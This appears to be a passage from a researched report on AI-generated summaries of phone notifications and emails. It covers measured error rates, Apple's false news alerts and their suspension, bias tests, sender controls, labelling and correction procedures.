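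An imperfect checker can still be useful, because a false alarm only means that the patient sees the original message. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of summaries contain a material error, and that a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 summaries, it catches 80 of the 100 wrong ones and also flags 495 good ones. The provider then shows the original for 575 messages, about 6% of the total, and the error rate among the summaries it does show falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The provider should therefore set the checker to flag a summary even when an error is uncertain. The real rates have to come from comparing the checker's labels with people's.

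### Error rates for news

The BBC ran the first large test of news answers. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and, in December 2024, asked them questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). It mostly used paid versions, and ChatGPT ran GPT-4o. BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them.

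The second round was much bigger. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. According to DW (2025), one of the broadcasters, the journalists who rated the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue.

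| Assistant, free version, May–June 2025 | Model | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | Default, not named | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% |
| Perplexity | Default, not named | 30% | 15% |

The headline figure of 45% is a poor guide to how often phone alerts are wrong, because much of it comes from missing or irrelevant citations, and alerts don't cite anything. The accuracy figure is a closer guide. Of all answers, 20% had a significant problem with facts or quotations, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% got one significantly wrong, which is probably the figure that matters most to a newspaper worried about false attribution. But even the accuracy figure includes answers that relied on old articles, and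 a summariser that is given the text doesn't choose its source.

The raters also worked for publishers, which want more control over how AI companies use their work. They weren't told which assistant wrote each answer, but they knew an AI had written it, so some may have been strict. Nobody rated answers by human journalists on the same form, so it is unclear how far below 45% a careful person would score.

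The BBC compared its own ratings from the two rounds to see whether the assistants had improved. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is probably not due to chance alone, but the BBC had switched from mostly paid versions to free ones and revised its method, so the cause is hard to identify. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size.

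No 2026 rerun of the EBU study has surfaced. In its press release, EBU (2025) expressed interest in repeating the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the 45% figure again in July. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that figure describes. The closest newer evidence is a benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports accurate answers to many questions, and none of the models repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. However, several gave rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all four. This is overgeneralisation again, in more recent models, and it matters to a clinic because health rules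 often differ between England and Scotland.

### Error rates for science summaries

The philosopher Uwe Peters and the physician Benjamin Chin-Yee studied overgeneralisation in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected almost 5,000 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. The worst performers, which included DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when the instructions asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have lasted.

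In the same study, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios overstate differences in likelihood when the event is common. If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 35%, or three and a half times as often. The human summaries came from experts writing for expert readers, as PsyPost points out, and a journalist in a hurry might have done worse. PsyPost also notes that the study covered mostly medical research and only a few kinds of prompt.

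Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. This seems right up to a point. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" may be good enough for a student who wants the gist of a paper, even if the trial covered only some kinds of patient. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that different audiences can interpret such unqualified sentences differently, and a provider usually doesn't know who is reading. A summary in a phone alert from a clinic should keep the qualifications, because the reader is likely to be a patient deciding what to do.

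### Apple's on-device model

The best evidence about a model that writes phone alerts comes from *On-Device Foundational Biases*, which the non-profit AI Forensics published in February 2026. The study tested Apple's model, which has about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). AI Forensics wrote 200 fictitious news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and ran each version ten times, for 8,000 summaries. The model mentioned ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

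The researchers also built more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, such as a doctor and a nurse, with a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the ambiguity, but the model chose one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 ambiguous scenarios, about matters such as religion, age and disability, it made an unsupported link 15% of the time. In one, a positive test result could have belonged to either of two clients, and the summary attributed it to the one who was gay. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, made unsupported links in only 6% of the same scenarios, so a small model can do better.

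These figures are not error rates for iPhone alerts. AI Forensics tested the model with its own app and texts, using the Foundation Models framework, which gives app developers direct access to the model behind Apple's AI features (Apple, 2025). The notification feature may add instructions or filters. Real messages also contain far fewer ambiguous pronouns than the test texts, which AppleInsider considers the biggest flaw in the research. Apple has released a new version of its phone software since February.

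Precision and recall can't detect the problem in the ethnicity result. A summary that mentions that a character is Asian is accurate, and one that doesn't mention that a character is white leaves out nothing important, so the problem appears only when someone compares the two. An auditor should therefore include pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as a name or a nationality, and check that the summaries differ only in that detail.

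### The sender's voice

A summary can get every fact right and still lose the writer's voice, as happened with the text from an old friend about learning to sail. Malik and Awan have measured a similar loss. They trained software to recognise authors from their writing, had an AI assistant rewrite held-out messages for clarity and professionalism, and counted how many authors the software could still identify. They call the drop in that number the idiolect erasure rate, an idiolect being one person's way of using language.

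The blog sample had 50 authors and 200 messages. LUAR, a model specialising in authorship, named the right author 81.5% of the time before the rewriting and 15% afterwards. On emails by 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose archive became public, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 18.8%. Accuracy barely changed on news articles, because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which was enough to identify the author. The paper, from August 2026, mainly used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash produced similar losses. Telling the assistant to keep the author's voice prevented little of the loss, whereas a conventional grammar corrector lowered accuracy by only 15 points.

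The rewritten messages stayed close to the originals in meaning throughout, so an ordinary fidelity check might well have passed them. This is another reason to show private messages word for word. The study has limits as evidence about assistant layers. It covered rewriting that senders request before sending, while a phone's summary is much shorter and keeps even less of the writer's style. Also, software failing to recognise an author doesn't prove that her sister would fail to recognise her.

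### One per cent on a million phones

None of these studies measured alerts as phones deliver them, so a provider has to choose its own limit, and 1% may sound strict. Suppose the software summarises 20 alerts a day on each of 1,000,000 phones, and 1% of the summaries contain a material error:

20 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 200,000

That is 200,000 wrong statements a day, each attributed to a sender who didn't write it. The average owner would get one every five days. At an error rate of 0.1%, there would still be 20,000 a day.

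BBC research that the EBU cites found that 42% of adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its story contained errors, and that audiences hold both the AI company and the news brand responsible. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, which may differ from what they actually do. Even so, the findings suggest senders will take part of the blame for 200,000 mistakes they had no chance to prevent.

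The multiplication gives a correct long-run average, but it describes a typical day only if errors are independent, meaning that one wrong summary does not make another more likely. If they were, the daily total would rarely differ from 200,000 by more than about 1,000. Real errors are correlated, because phones that run the same model on the same notice will often make the same mistake.

In the extreme case, 20 organisations each send one notice a day to all million phones, and every phone produces the same summary. The long-run average is still 200,000 errors a day, but about 82% of days would have no errors, and on the rest at least a million people would read the same false statement. The boil-water alert is the obvious worry, and the water company cannot tell from the average how bad its worst day could be.

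Correlated errors are easier to prevent, though, because one check can stop many of them. A clinic's app developer could run each notice through Apple's model before sending it, using the same framework as AI Forensics, and reword any sentence the model gets wrong. The test would be imperfect because the notification feature may behave differently, but it takes only a few seconds.

### How many summaries to check

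If an auditor checks 300 summaries and finds no material errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so software with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% an upper bound with 95% confidence. The bound after n clean checks is about 3 divided by n, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

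Each error found raises the number of checks needed to bound the rate at 1%, to about 475 with one error and about 630 with two. The auditor has to fix the number of checks in advance, because continuing until the figures look good makes a misleadingly good result more likely. She also has to allow for errors reviewers miss. If they notice only 80% of material errors, 300 clean checks bound the true rate at about 1.25%.

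Correlation does more damage here than in the daily total. Imagine that the 300 checks consist of 30 notices, each summarised ten times. If a notice that goes wrong once goes wrong every time, the auditor has really made 30 checks, and the bound is about 10%. The usual correction for cases in between is

effective checks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of summaries of each notice and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m at 10 and r at 0.5, the 300 checks are worth about 55, which gives a bound of about 5.5%.

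The published studies have this weakness too. The EBU's 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, which varied widely in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different overall result. The 8,000 summaries in AI Forensics' ethnicity test also came from only 200 stories.

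Repeating a message still shows whether the software gives the same answer each time, but to measure the error rate the auditor should use 3,000 different messages from many senders. These should include enough notices about medicines and money to give those notices a separate error rate, because good results on 2,900 harmless delivery updates could hide a high error rate on prescriptions. Real messages are private, and a provider that processes them on users' phones has no copies to test. It can ask volunteers to donate some or write its own, as AI Forensics did, though invented messages may be tidier than real ones.

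Each language also needs its own sample, since errors in Georgian may be unrelated to errors in English. The EBU wants AI companies to publish results by language and market. Testing 14 languages at 0.1% would take 42,000 checks, or 1,400 hours of work at two minutes each. A large provider can easily do this once, but it would have to repeat the work for each new model, because the results apply only to the model tested.

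## Notification summaries on phones: labelling, correcting and withdrawing them

The phone alert did the worst job of the four tools that handled the clinic's notice. The failures of phone summaries are also the best documented, because some appeared under the names of the BBC and the New York Times. Apple responded by relabelling the summaries, then switched some off and brought them back eight months later.

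### The Apple case

Apple introduced notification summaries with iOS 18.1 in autumn 2024, and they reached most of the world with iOS 18.2 in December. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* reports that they were on by default. Within days, the BBC complained to Apple about a false headline saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature. Vincent Berthier, the head of its technology and journalism desk, said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". By then, a false alert about Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest had also affected the New York Times.

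On one Friday in early January 2025, iPhone users received AI-generated alerts that Luke Littler had won the darts world championship, before he had played the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The second alert was a garbled summary of a story about a Brazilian player, as MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* explains. The BBC called for an urgent fix.

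Apple first responded by promising an update within weeks to make clearer which text was a summary, and by asking users to "report a concern" about any summary that looked wrong, Android Authority reported. Until then, a small icon had been the only sign that a notification was summarised. A clearer label would have helped readers see that the BBC hadn't written the line about Nadal, but the line would still have been a false claim about his private life.

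By mid-January Apple had stopped summarising alerts from news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Apple probably included entertainment apps because some of them, such as YouTube and Podcasts, also send alerts that read like headlines.

The summaries returned for everyone with iOS 26 in September 2025, although the BBC had asked Apple not to reactivate them. This time Apple prompted users to choose separately whether to turn them on for "News & Entertainment", "Communication & Social" and all other apps. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes the red warning shown with the "News & Entertainment" option: "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." Apple also added the caption "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" to each summarised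 news alert.

Apple didn't publish error rates or explain in detail what it had changed in the model. The 9to5Mac reviewer had noticed about one wrong summary a week under iOS 18. A month after iOS 26 came out, he couldn't recall any under the new version and had found no reports of public controversy. This is mildly encouraging, but he would have noticed an error only if he had also read the original or if the summary was absurd.

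No false headline as prominent as the Mangione one seems to have become news in 2026, though AI Forensics' tests that February showed Apple's model still making unsupported connections. Pushwoosh, which sells software for sending alerts, tells its customers that iOS 27 summarises more aggressively and hides more alerts altogether. This is weak evidence, because Pushwoosh gives no measurements and sells tools for coping with the problem.

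### Why bundles go wrong

Apple's software summarises long alerts and also condenses a stack of alerts from one app into a single line. Condensing a stack is riskier because the model can attach a name from one alert to an event from another. If three headlines each name one person and one event, there are three correct ways to pair a person with an event and six wrong ones. With five headlines, there are five correct pairings and 20 wrong ones. The model doesn't choose pairings at random, but each extra headline gives it more ways to make this mistake.

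The model also has very little room for each summary. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* gives an example from the iOS 26 test version, in which five items from Apple's own news app were reduced to three fragments: "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". According to heise online, every point was true, but the summary as a whole made little sense. An alert is already a summary of an article, so it leaves out most of the context, and the model can't open the article to check who did what. Giving it the article would mean reaching into the app or following the link, which heise online thinks would be hard to reconcile with Apple's privacy promises.

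The logo beside the summary makes these errors worse because readers take the words as the sender's own. How much harm this does, and to whom, depends on whom the logo represents. When a summary merges a news app's stories badly, the publisher gets the blame. In a messaging app such as WhatsApp, the logo is the app's, but the people misquoted are the friends in the chat.

A safer design for news and official notices would show the latest alert in the sender's words, followed by a count such as "4 more from BBC News". The reader would learn less at a glance, but the software could not mix up names and events because it would not be summarising them.

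### What Pixel and Samsung phones summarise

Google's feature is much narrower. On Pixel phones it covers only messaging apps such as Google Messages and WhatsApp, and it is off until the owner turns it on, according to Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications*. It skips brief texts and works only in English or Japanese. Summaries have a sparkle icon, and expanding one shows the whole thread. A test version of Android 17 moved the setting to a new menu called "Notification Intelligence", but Droid Life found no change in how the feature worked.

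One Android Authority reviewer used the Pixel summaries for over two months and never noticed an invented fact, but he had seen the feature work as intended ten times at most. By the reasoning that auditors use for larger samples, ten summaries without errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%, so his experience is better evidence that the feature seldom runs than that it is accurate.

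Samsung's version arrived with the Galaxy S26 in early 2026 and reached the S25 in June, according to PhoneArena's *Samsung might not be done with the Galaxy S25 yet*. It too covers only conversations in supported apps and runs on the phone. Samsung may soon widen its scope. *One UI 9.5’s leaked Daily Brief could summarize your emails and notifications* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes an unreleased feature that would condense emails and alerts from many apps under headings such as Finance and Bookings. Readers would be less likely to mistake text under a heading for a sender's own words, but the feature could merge alerts from different apps, such as a clinic's and a pharmacy's, which a summary of one app's notifications can't do.

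| | iPhone | Pixel | Samsung Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it summarises | Long or stacked alerts, all kinds of app | Long conversations in popular messaging apps | Conversations in supported apps |
| Who starts it | Owner, by category (on by default in 2024) | Owner; off by default | Owner |
| Can the owner exclude an app? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can an app exempt its alerts? | No known setting | No general setting | No general setting |

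Google and Samsung have avoided an embarrassment like Apple's because their summaries have a narrower scope, which doesn't prove that those summaries are more accurate. If a Pixel attributes one cousin's opinion to another in a family chat, nobody outside the family hears about it, whereas a false BBC headline reaches people who will post a screenshot.

### Whether an app can exempt its own alerts

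The clinic's app developer would like to send the blood-test notice with an instruction not to reword it, but the iPhone seems to have no such instruction. Pushwoosh lists three fields that a sender controls, and none of them prevents rewording. The thread ID determines which alerts the phone groups together, the relevance score affects where an alert appears in a stack, and the interruption level lets an urgent alert through when the owner has silenced others.

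Nothing in Pushwoosh's description of that last field suggests that marking an alert urgent stops the AI from rewording it. Pushwoosh notes that time-sensitive alerts break through "the scheduled summary", but that is an older iPhone feature that delivers alerts in a batch at set times.

Google's *Notification.Builder*, the reference page for developers who create Android alerts, includes a method called setHasSummarizedContent, added in version 36.1 of the system's programming interface. An app uses it to declare that a computer summarised the alert's text from other sources. The system "may" then style the alert differently or decide not to summarise it again, so the phone can ignore the declaration. An app has no equivalent way to ask the phone not to reword a person's own words. A clinic whose receptionist wrote the notice would have to declare falsely that a computer had summarised it.

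For now, the clinic's notice is mostly safe from being summarised on Android because it isn't a conversation. Google tells developers to reserve the conversation format for exchanges between people, and excludes messages from one active speaker to many passive readers. The clinic should follow that advice and send announcements as ordinary alerts. A chat between a nurse and a patient does belong in the conversation format, so the phone may summarise it.

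This protection may not last. Reynolds's *Merge "Expand support for summarization" into main* added a switch to Android's source code that would let the phone summarise notifications "of any type". The same change lets an app supply its own summary, which the phone could show in place of the full text. That would be better for senders than only being able to refuse summaries, because the clinic could write "Blood tests move to Mill Street 14 Dec" itself. But a feature in the source code isn't necessarily released, and Google's *Class android.app.Notification.Builder* (2026), which lists what Android 17 adds for developers, includes the declaration but not the app-supplied summary.

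Until phone makers offer an exemption, a sender has two workarounds. It can write each alert so that the first few words state the main point and the alert makes sense alone, as Pushwoosh advises. Or it can leave out the details and send only a prompt, such as "Hillside Clinic has changed your blood-test details. Open the app to read them." This leaves little for a summary to distort, but some patients won't open the app, and they will be worse off than if they had read a decent summary.

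If any app could exempt its alerts from summaries and show their full text on the locked screen, advertisers would do so, and the owner would lose the relief that made summaries attractive. To prevent this, the phone maker could let exempt alerts keep the sender's wording without guaranteeing room for all of it. An exempt alert that is too long would appear as its first complete sentence, and the owner could still silence the app.

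### What a label has to do

A reader looking at a locked screen needs to know that the sender didn't write the summary, who or what did, that it may be wrong, and how to see the original message. Apple's first label, a small icon, conveyed only the first of these, and only to people who already knew what the icon meant. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* now says that summaries appear in italics and that tapping one shows the full text. Italics also work only for people who know what they mean, and they don't help blind users unless the screen reader speaks a label.

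The changes in iOS 26 were an improvement. The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" appears on the alert itself and names the company responsible. The more useful warning, that the meaning may have changed, appears on the settings screen when the owner makes her choice. The alerts she reads months later don't include it, and other people who glance at her phone may never have seen it.

Apple also reserved the caption for news and entertainment apps, so alerts from the clinic, which fall under "all other apps", get the weaker marking. This division reflects past complaints more than possible harm, since a wrong alert about warfarin is more dangerous than a wrong one about darts.

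A complete label could fit on one short line: "Your iPhone's summary of 3 alerts. May contain errors. Tap for originals." It should appear directly under the sender's name, where readers look to see who is speaking, in type as large as the summary's. The label takes up space that could hold a dozen words of summary, and if both don't fit, the phone should show the original's first sentence instead.

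It is unclear whether people would notice even this label. Apple, Google and Samsung have not published figures on how many owners notice their current marks, and no independent study of labels on locked screens has surfaced. A provider could test this fairly cheaply by showing people a locked screen for five seconds, with some alerts summarised and some not, then hiding it and asking who wrote each one. If half the participants saw the icon and italics and half saw the full sentence, about 100 people in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 40% to 60%.

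### Whether a label changes how readers see the sender

Labels could also hurt the person whose message the phone has summarised. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) had people imagine getting a text message from a friend. In the first experiment, with 119 participants, the friend either apologised for a badly received event or blamed them for it. Some of the messages ended with the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

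Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like this. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means participants thought both equally likely to write the message. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, though that smaller shift could be chance.

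In a second experiment with 280 people, the label cut John's warmth rating for an apology from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7, and for a thank-you from 5.59 to 4.76. It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. So readers treated the words as weaker evidence about John, whether they made him look warm or cold, rather than treating the use of AI as proof of coldness. They also thought he was less competent, and when asked why he had used AI, most often guessed that he needed help finding the words.

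In these experiments, the sender had chosen to use AI. With notification summaries, the recipient's phone applies the AI, and the friend who wrote about learning to sail has no part in it. A reader who understands this has no reason to think less of his friend's competence or effort. Some of the dampening should still carry over, because the friend's wording conveyed warmth, and a summary like "offers condolences" removes that wording.

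According to TechRadar's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification summaries*, software engineer Nick Spreen learned from a summary beginning "No longer in a relationship" that his girlfriend had broken up with him. The summary did not show whether she had written kindly or cruelly.

The penalty that Khadpe and colleagues measured could return in full if readers misunderstand the label. A sparkle icon next to a friend's name might mean that the phone summarised his message or that he had a chatbot write it. "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" is clearer, but Apple's AI also helps people compose messages, so a reader could still wonder whether the sender had used it. "Summarised by your iPhone" would remove most of the doubt. Researchers could also test this by showing people the same condolence message with each label and asking them to rate the friend's warmth.

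### Correcting an alert that people have already read

Apple's system for reporting errors relies on recipients, who are badly placed to notice them because they usually read the original only if something makes them suspicious. Senders know what the original said but can't see the summaries. The BBC could complain because it is famous and people showed it screenshots. Nadal, whom a summary misrepresented, was neither sender nor recipient, yet he had perhaps the strongest complaint.

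A provider therefore needs to take reports from recipients, senders and people named in summaries. Recipients need a button on the alert, one tap away, that attaches both the summary and the original if they agree to share them. The other two groups need an address where staff accept screenshots and reply within hours. Apple has not said how many reports it received, according to MacRumors, so outsiders can't judge whether its report button worked.

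Senders could also preview the summary. When a developer submits an alert for thousands of phones, the provider could run it through the same model and return the summary, both alone and in a bundle with the app's other recent alerts. The clinic would then see "Clinic moves to Mill Street" before its patients did. This needs no access to anyone's phone, so it would work even for summaries made on the device, which neither the sender nor the provider can see.

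Once an error is confirmed, the provider has to reach people who have already read it. An ordinary correction from the sender is unreliable, because the phone may summarise that too, and fold it into a stack with the weather. A workable procedure would be:

1. Stop summarising the original alert, so that phones which haven't yet shown it display the sender's words.
2. Replace the summary with the original on phones where it is still on screen.
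3. Send the alert's identification number to all phones. Each phone keeps a list, for perhaps a week, of the alerts it has summarised, and only those that find a match show a correction.
4. Issue the correction in the provider's name, word for word, and never summarise it.

The third step lets the provider send a correction without learning who read what. The provider can't tell which phones summarised the alert wrongly, since each phone bundles a different set of unread alerts and may have made a different mistake or none. The correction therefore has to be slightly tentative: "Your iPhone may have summarised a BBC News alert wrongly on Friday. The BBC's alert read as follows." It should give the original alert and leave out the error, because repeating a false claim about someone's sexuality to deny it would spread the claim to owners whose phones had summarised the story correctly.

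Corrections should be rare, or people will swipe them away. They are worth sending for errors about health, safety, money or a named person, but not for garbled sports results, because fans would soon learn the real result anyway.

Apple promised to label future summaries, but it seems not to have corrected the false alerts of 2024 and 2025 for the people who read them. For example, one alert claimed that Mangione had attempted suicide, and there is no sign that Apple told its readers the BBC had not reported this.

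### When to switch a category off

Apple was right to suspend the summaries, but it did so about a month after the BBC complained. A provider will probably decide faster if it sets its threshold for suspension before launch, when nobody is yet defending a flagship feature. One possible rule is to stop summarising an app's alerts after one confirmed false statement about a named person's death, crime or private life, or one wrong safety instruction. After a second such error in the same category within a month, from any app, the provider would stop summarising the whole category until it had found the cause.

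Under that rule, Apple would have acted in December. The Netanyahu alert appeared in November 2024 and the Mangione alert a few weeks later, so news summaries would have stopped before the alerts about Littler and Nadal. With hundreds of millions of summaries a day, the rule would often switch categories off unless the error rate were very low. That seems acceptable for news, since phone owners would only go back to reading headlines that professionals wrote to be short.

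The switch should also work remotely. Apple delivered its suspension in a software update, which protects only the phones that install it. A setting that phones check daily could stop summaries for one app, one category or one language within a day.

Switching a withdrawn feature back on should also require meeting a threshold. Apple did well to ask owners again, category by category, instead of restoring the old default. It should also have published test results for news alerts, including bundled ones, and let the publishers who had complained try the new version on their own headlines, because the BBC had no way to assess the feature it was objecting to.

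Apple's choice of which summaries to pause deserves more criticism than its timing. The model that misread headlines also summarised alerts from clinics, banks and pharmacies, and Apple left those summaries running throughout. Newsrooms have staff who watch their own headlines, and readers who post the funny mistakes. A clinic that gets a few puzzled phone calls may never connect them with the summaries on patients' phones, so a provider that waits for public complaints will switch off the wrong categories first. It would do better to sample summaries from each category itself, starting with health.

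## Summaries in email inboxes

The clinic also emailed its notice, and a patient saw a one-line preview that was accurate but left out the instruction about warfarin. An inbox has more room for a summary than a locked screen, and the original is normally one tap away. But people also use the inbox to decide which messages to skip, so a bland or mistaken summary may be all they read.

### How four email programs do it

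Apple Mail shows a short summary of each email in the inbox, as Apple's *Check your email in Mail on iPhone* explains. The summary replaces the preview text, the first lines of the email. Inside the email, a Summarize button produces a longer summary above the message. The inbox summaries start once the device's owner turns on Apple Intelligence, and Mac users can switch back to the preview text.

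In Gmail, an AI Overview condenses a thread after the recipient opens it. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* tells readers to click for it, but Jacobs reports in *Gmail now shows AI-generated summaries by default on mobile* that the phone app began showing some unprompted in 2025. Summary cards sit above the inbox and show deliveries, bills and bookings (Google, *Use summary cards in Gmail*). AI Inbox is a separate view that lists suggested tasks and topics in place of messages, and Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes it as a beta for US users.

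Yahoo (2024) announced one-line AI summaries for the Yahoo Mail phone app. Techmesto's *How to Disable AI Summaries and Subject in new Yahoo Mail* describes them replacing subject lines by default in the inbox's Priority section, which goes further than the other email services covered here. We found no Yahoo help page on the feature, so the setting for turning it off in the table comes from Library Freedom Project's guide *Avoiding AI* (2026).

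Outlook is the most restrained because its AI assistant, Copilot, summarises a thread only when the reader asks. Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* adds that the summary may include numbered citations that open the cited emails.

The dates are the months in which the guides read as described.

| Program and guide | When the summary appears | What it replaces | Default | Turning it off | Way back to the original |
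|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Mail (iPhone, October 2026; Mac, May 2026) | Before opening; longer version on request | Preview text | On with Apple Intelligence | Its own switch | Open the email |
| Gmail AI Overview (August 2026) | After opening | Nothing; sits above the thread | Needs smart features on | Turn off smart features; AI writing and proofreading go too | Thread is below |
| Gmail summary cards (March 2026) | Before opening | Nothing; sits above the inbox | Off in the European Economic Area, UK, Japan and Switzerland; on elsewhere | Turn off smart features for Gmail, Chat and Meet | Link to the emails used |
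| Gmail AI Inbox (June 2026) | Before opening | The message list, within that view | US beta, English only | Its own tick box | Link beside each item |
| Yahoo Mail (outside guide, March 2026) | Before opening; longer version after | Some subject lines and previews | On | Its own switch | Open the email |
| Outlook with Copilot (September 2026) | After opening, on request | Nothing | Nothing appears until the reader asks | Don't ask; employers can remove the button | Numbered citations, in some summaries |

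To turn off Gmail's summaries, a user must give up its "smart features", which include automatic sorting, suggested replies and calendar entries made from emails, according to Kyoto University's *What are smart features in Gmail?*. A patient who leaves the summaries on may only want her mail sorted, so the setting is poor evidence that she wants it paraphrased. Google could give the cards and overviews their own tick box, as it has for AI Inbox. The need for one became more pressing in June, when Google extended the overviews to free accounts worldwide, as Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reported.

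Outlook also has an optional tool that does change the message list. Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* says the tool replaces the first line of a message with a headline explaining why Copilot ranked it high or low. The preview of the clinic's notice might then show a reason to read it and none of the clinic's own text.

For senders, Yahoo's design probably matters most, because it can replace the subject line, which is already the sender's own summary. If the clinic's subject is "Blood tests move to 8 Mill Street on 14 December", a patient using Apple Mail can notice when the AI line beneath it disagrees, but a Yahoo user whose inbox has replaced the subject can't make that comparison.

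EQL, which runs online launches of sought-after products such as trainers, heard from users who had received winning messages that began "You've been selected". EQL's emails to winners didn't contain those words. Its engineers searched their code and found the phrase only in some very old launches. They then noticed that all the affected users were on Yahoo Mail, and blamed Yahoo's new summaries. Thousands of people were affected, and EQL needed their screenshots to work out why because its own records didn't show the fault.

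### What a sender can control

In March 2025 a marketing company asked on Apple's developer forum whether a sender could tell Apple Mail not to summarise an email. It wanted the program to show its preheader, a line that senders write to appear as preview text. In the post, *Apple Mail, Pre-header, Apple Intelligence* (2025), the company acknowledged that recipients could turn the summaries off but wanted senders to have a say too.

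Apple seems to offer senders no way to opt out. In *Apple Intelligence and email*, Merlin (2024) tried the tags that websites use to refuse crawlers, as well as descriptions and headings in the email's code, and none of them changed the summary. Apple's model used the preheader as one input among many and never displayed it as written. Merlin ran those tests on iOS 18.2, but when she updated the guide in August 2026, she still told senders that they couldn't opt out.

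The other programs offer senders no general exemption either. White reports in *We’ve Lost Preview Text for Email. Are Subject Lines Next?* that Gmail replaces the preview text of some promotional emails with offers its software has extracted, and that neither the sender nor the recipient can opt out. Encryption comes closest to an exemption, since AI Inbox and Outlook's prioritising tool skip encrypted emails, but it is awkward for a clinic because many patients would need extra steps to open the notice.

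Not every loss of control over the preview deserves a remedy. Merlin regrets the end of jokes that began in the subject line and finished in the preview. That is a real loss to the writer, but companies also use preview text to tease people into opening emails, and a recipient may prefer "10% off until Friday" to "You'll want to see this". Senders have a much stronger complaint when the summary is false. White shows a Gmail card that wrongly put "50% off" at the top of an email from the clothing retailer Duluth Trading. A customer who relies on that card may argue with the shop over an offer it never made.

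### Writing for the summariser

Because senders can't opt out of these summaries, they have started writing emails that models will summarise well. The most common advice is to use live text, which software can read, instead of putting words inside images. Merlin found that Apple's model ignored both text in images and the written descriptions attached to them for blind readers. If a company puts a webinar's date and title in a banner image, the summary may draw on whatever minor text is left. Salesforce, which sells email marketing software, warns of reports that Android summaries of such emails pick up the footer, with its contact details and unsubscribe link.

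Salesforce also advises senders to put key content first and to use structured markup, which labels items such as a discount or an expiry date in a form software can read. Markup had no effect on Apple's summaries in Merlin's tests. Google and Yahoo accept it for promotional offers, but White says they don't always honour it.

Much of this advice also helps people who read the email itself. If the clinic moved "If you take warfarin, do not skip this test" to the top of its notice, the model would be more likely to keep it, and a patient who reads only two lines would be more likely to see it. Live text, unlike text inside an image, can still be read when an email program blocks images.

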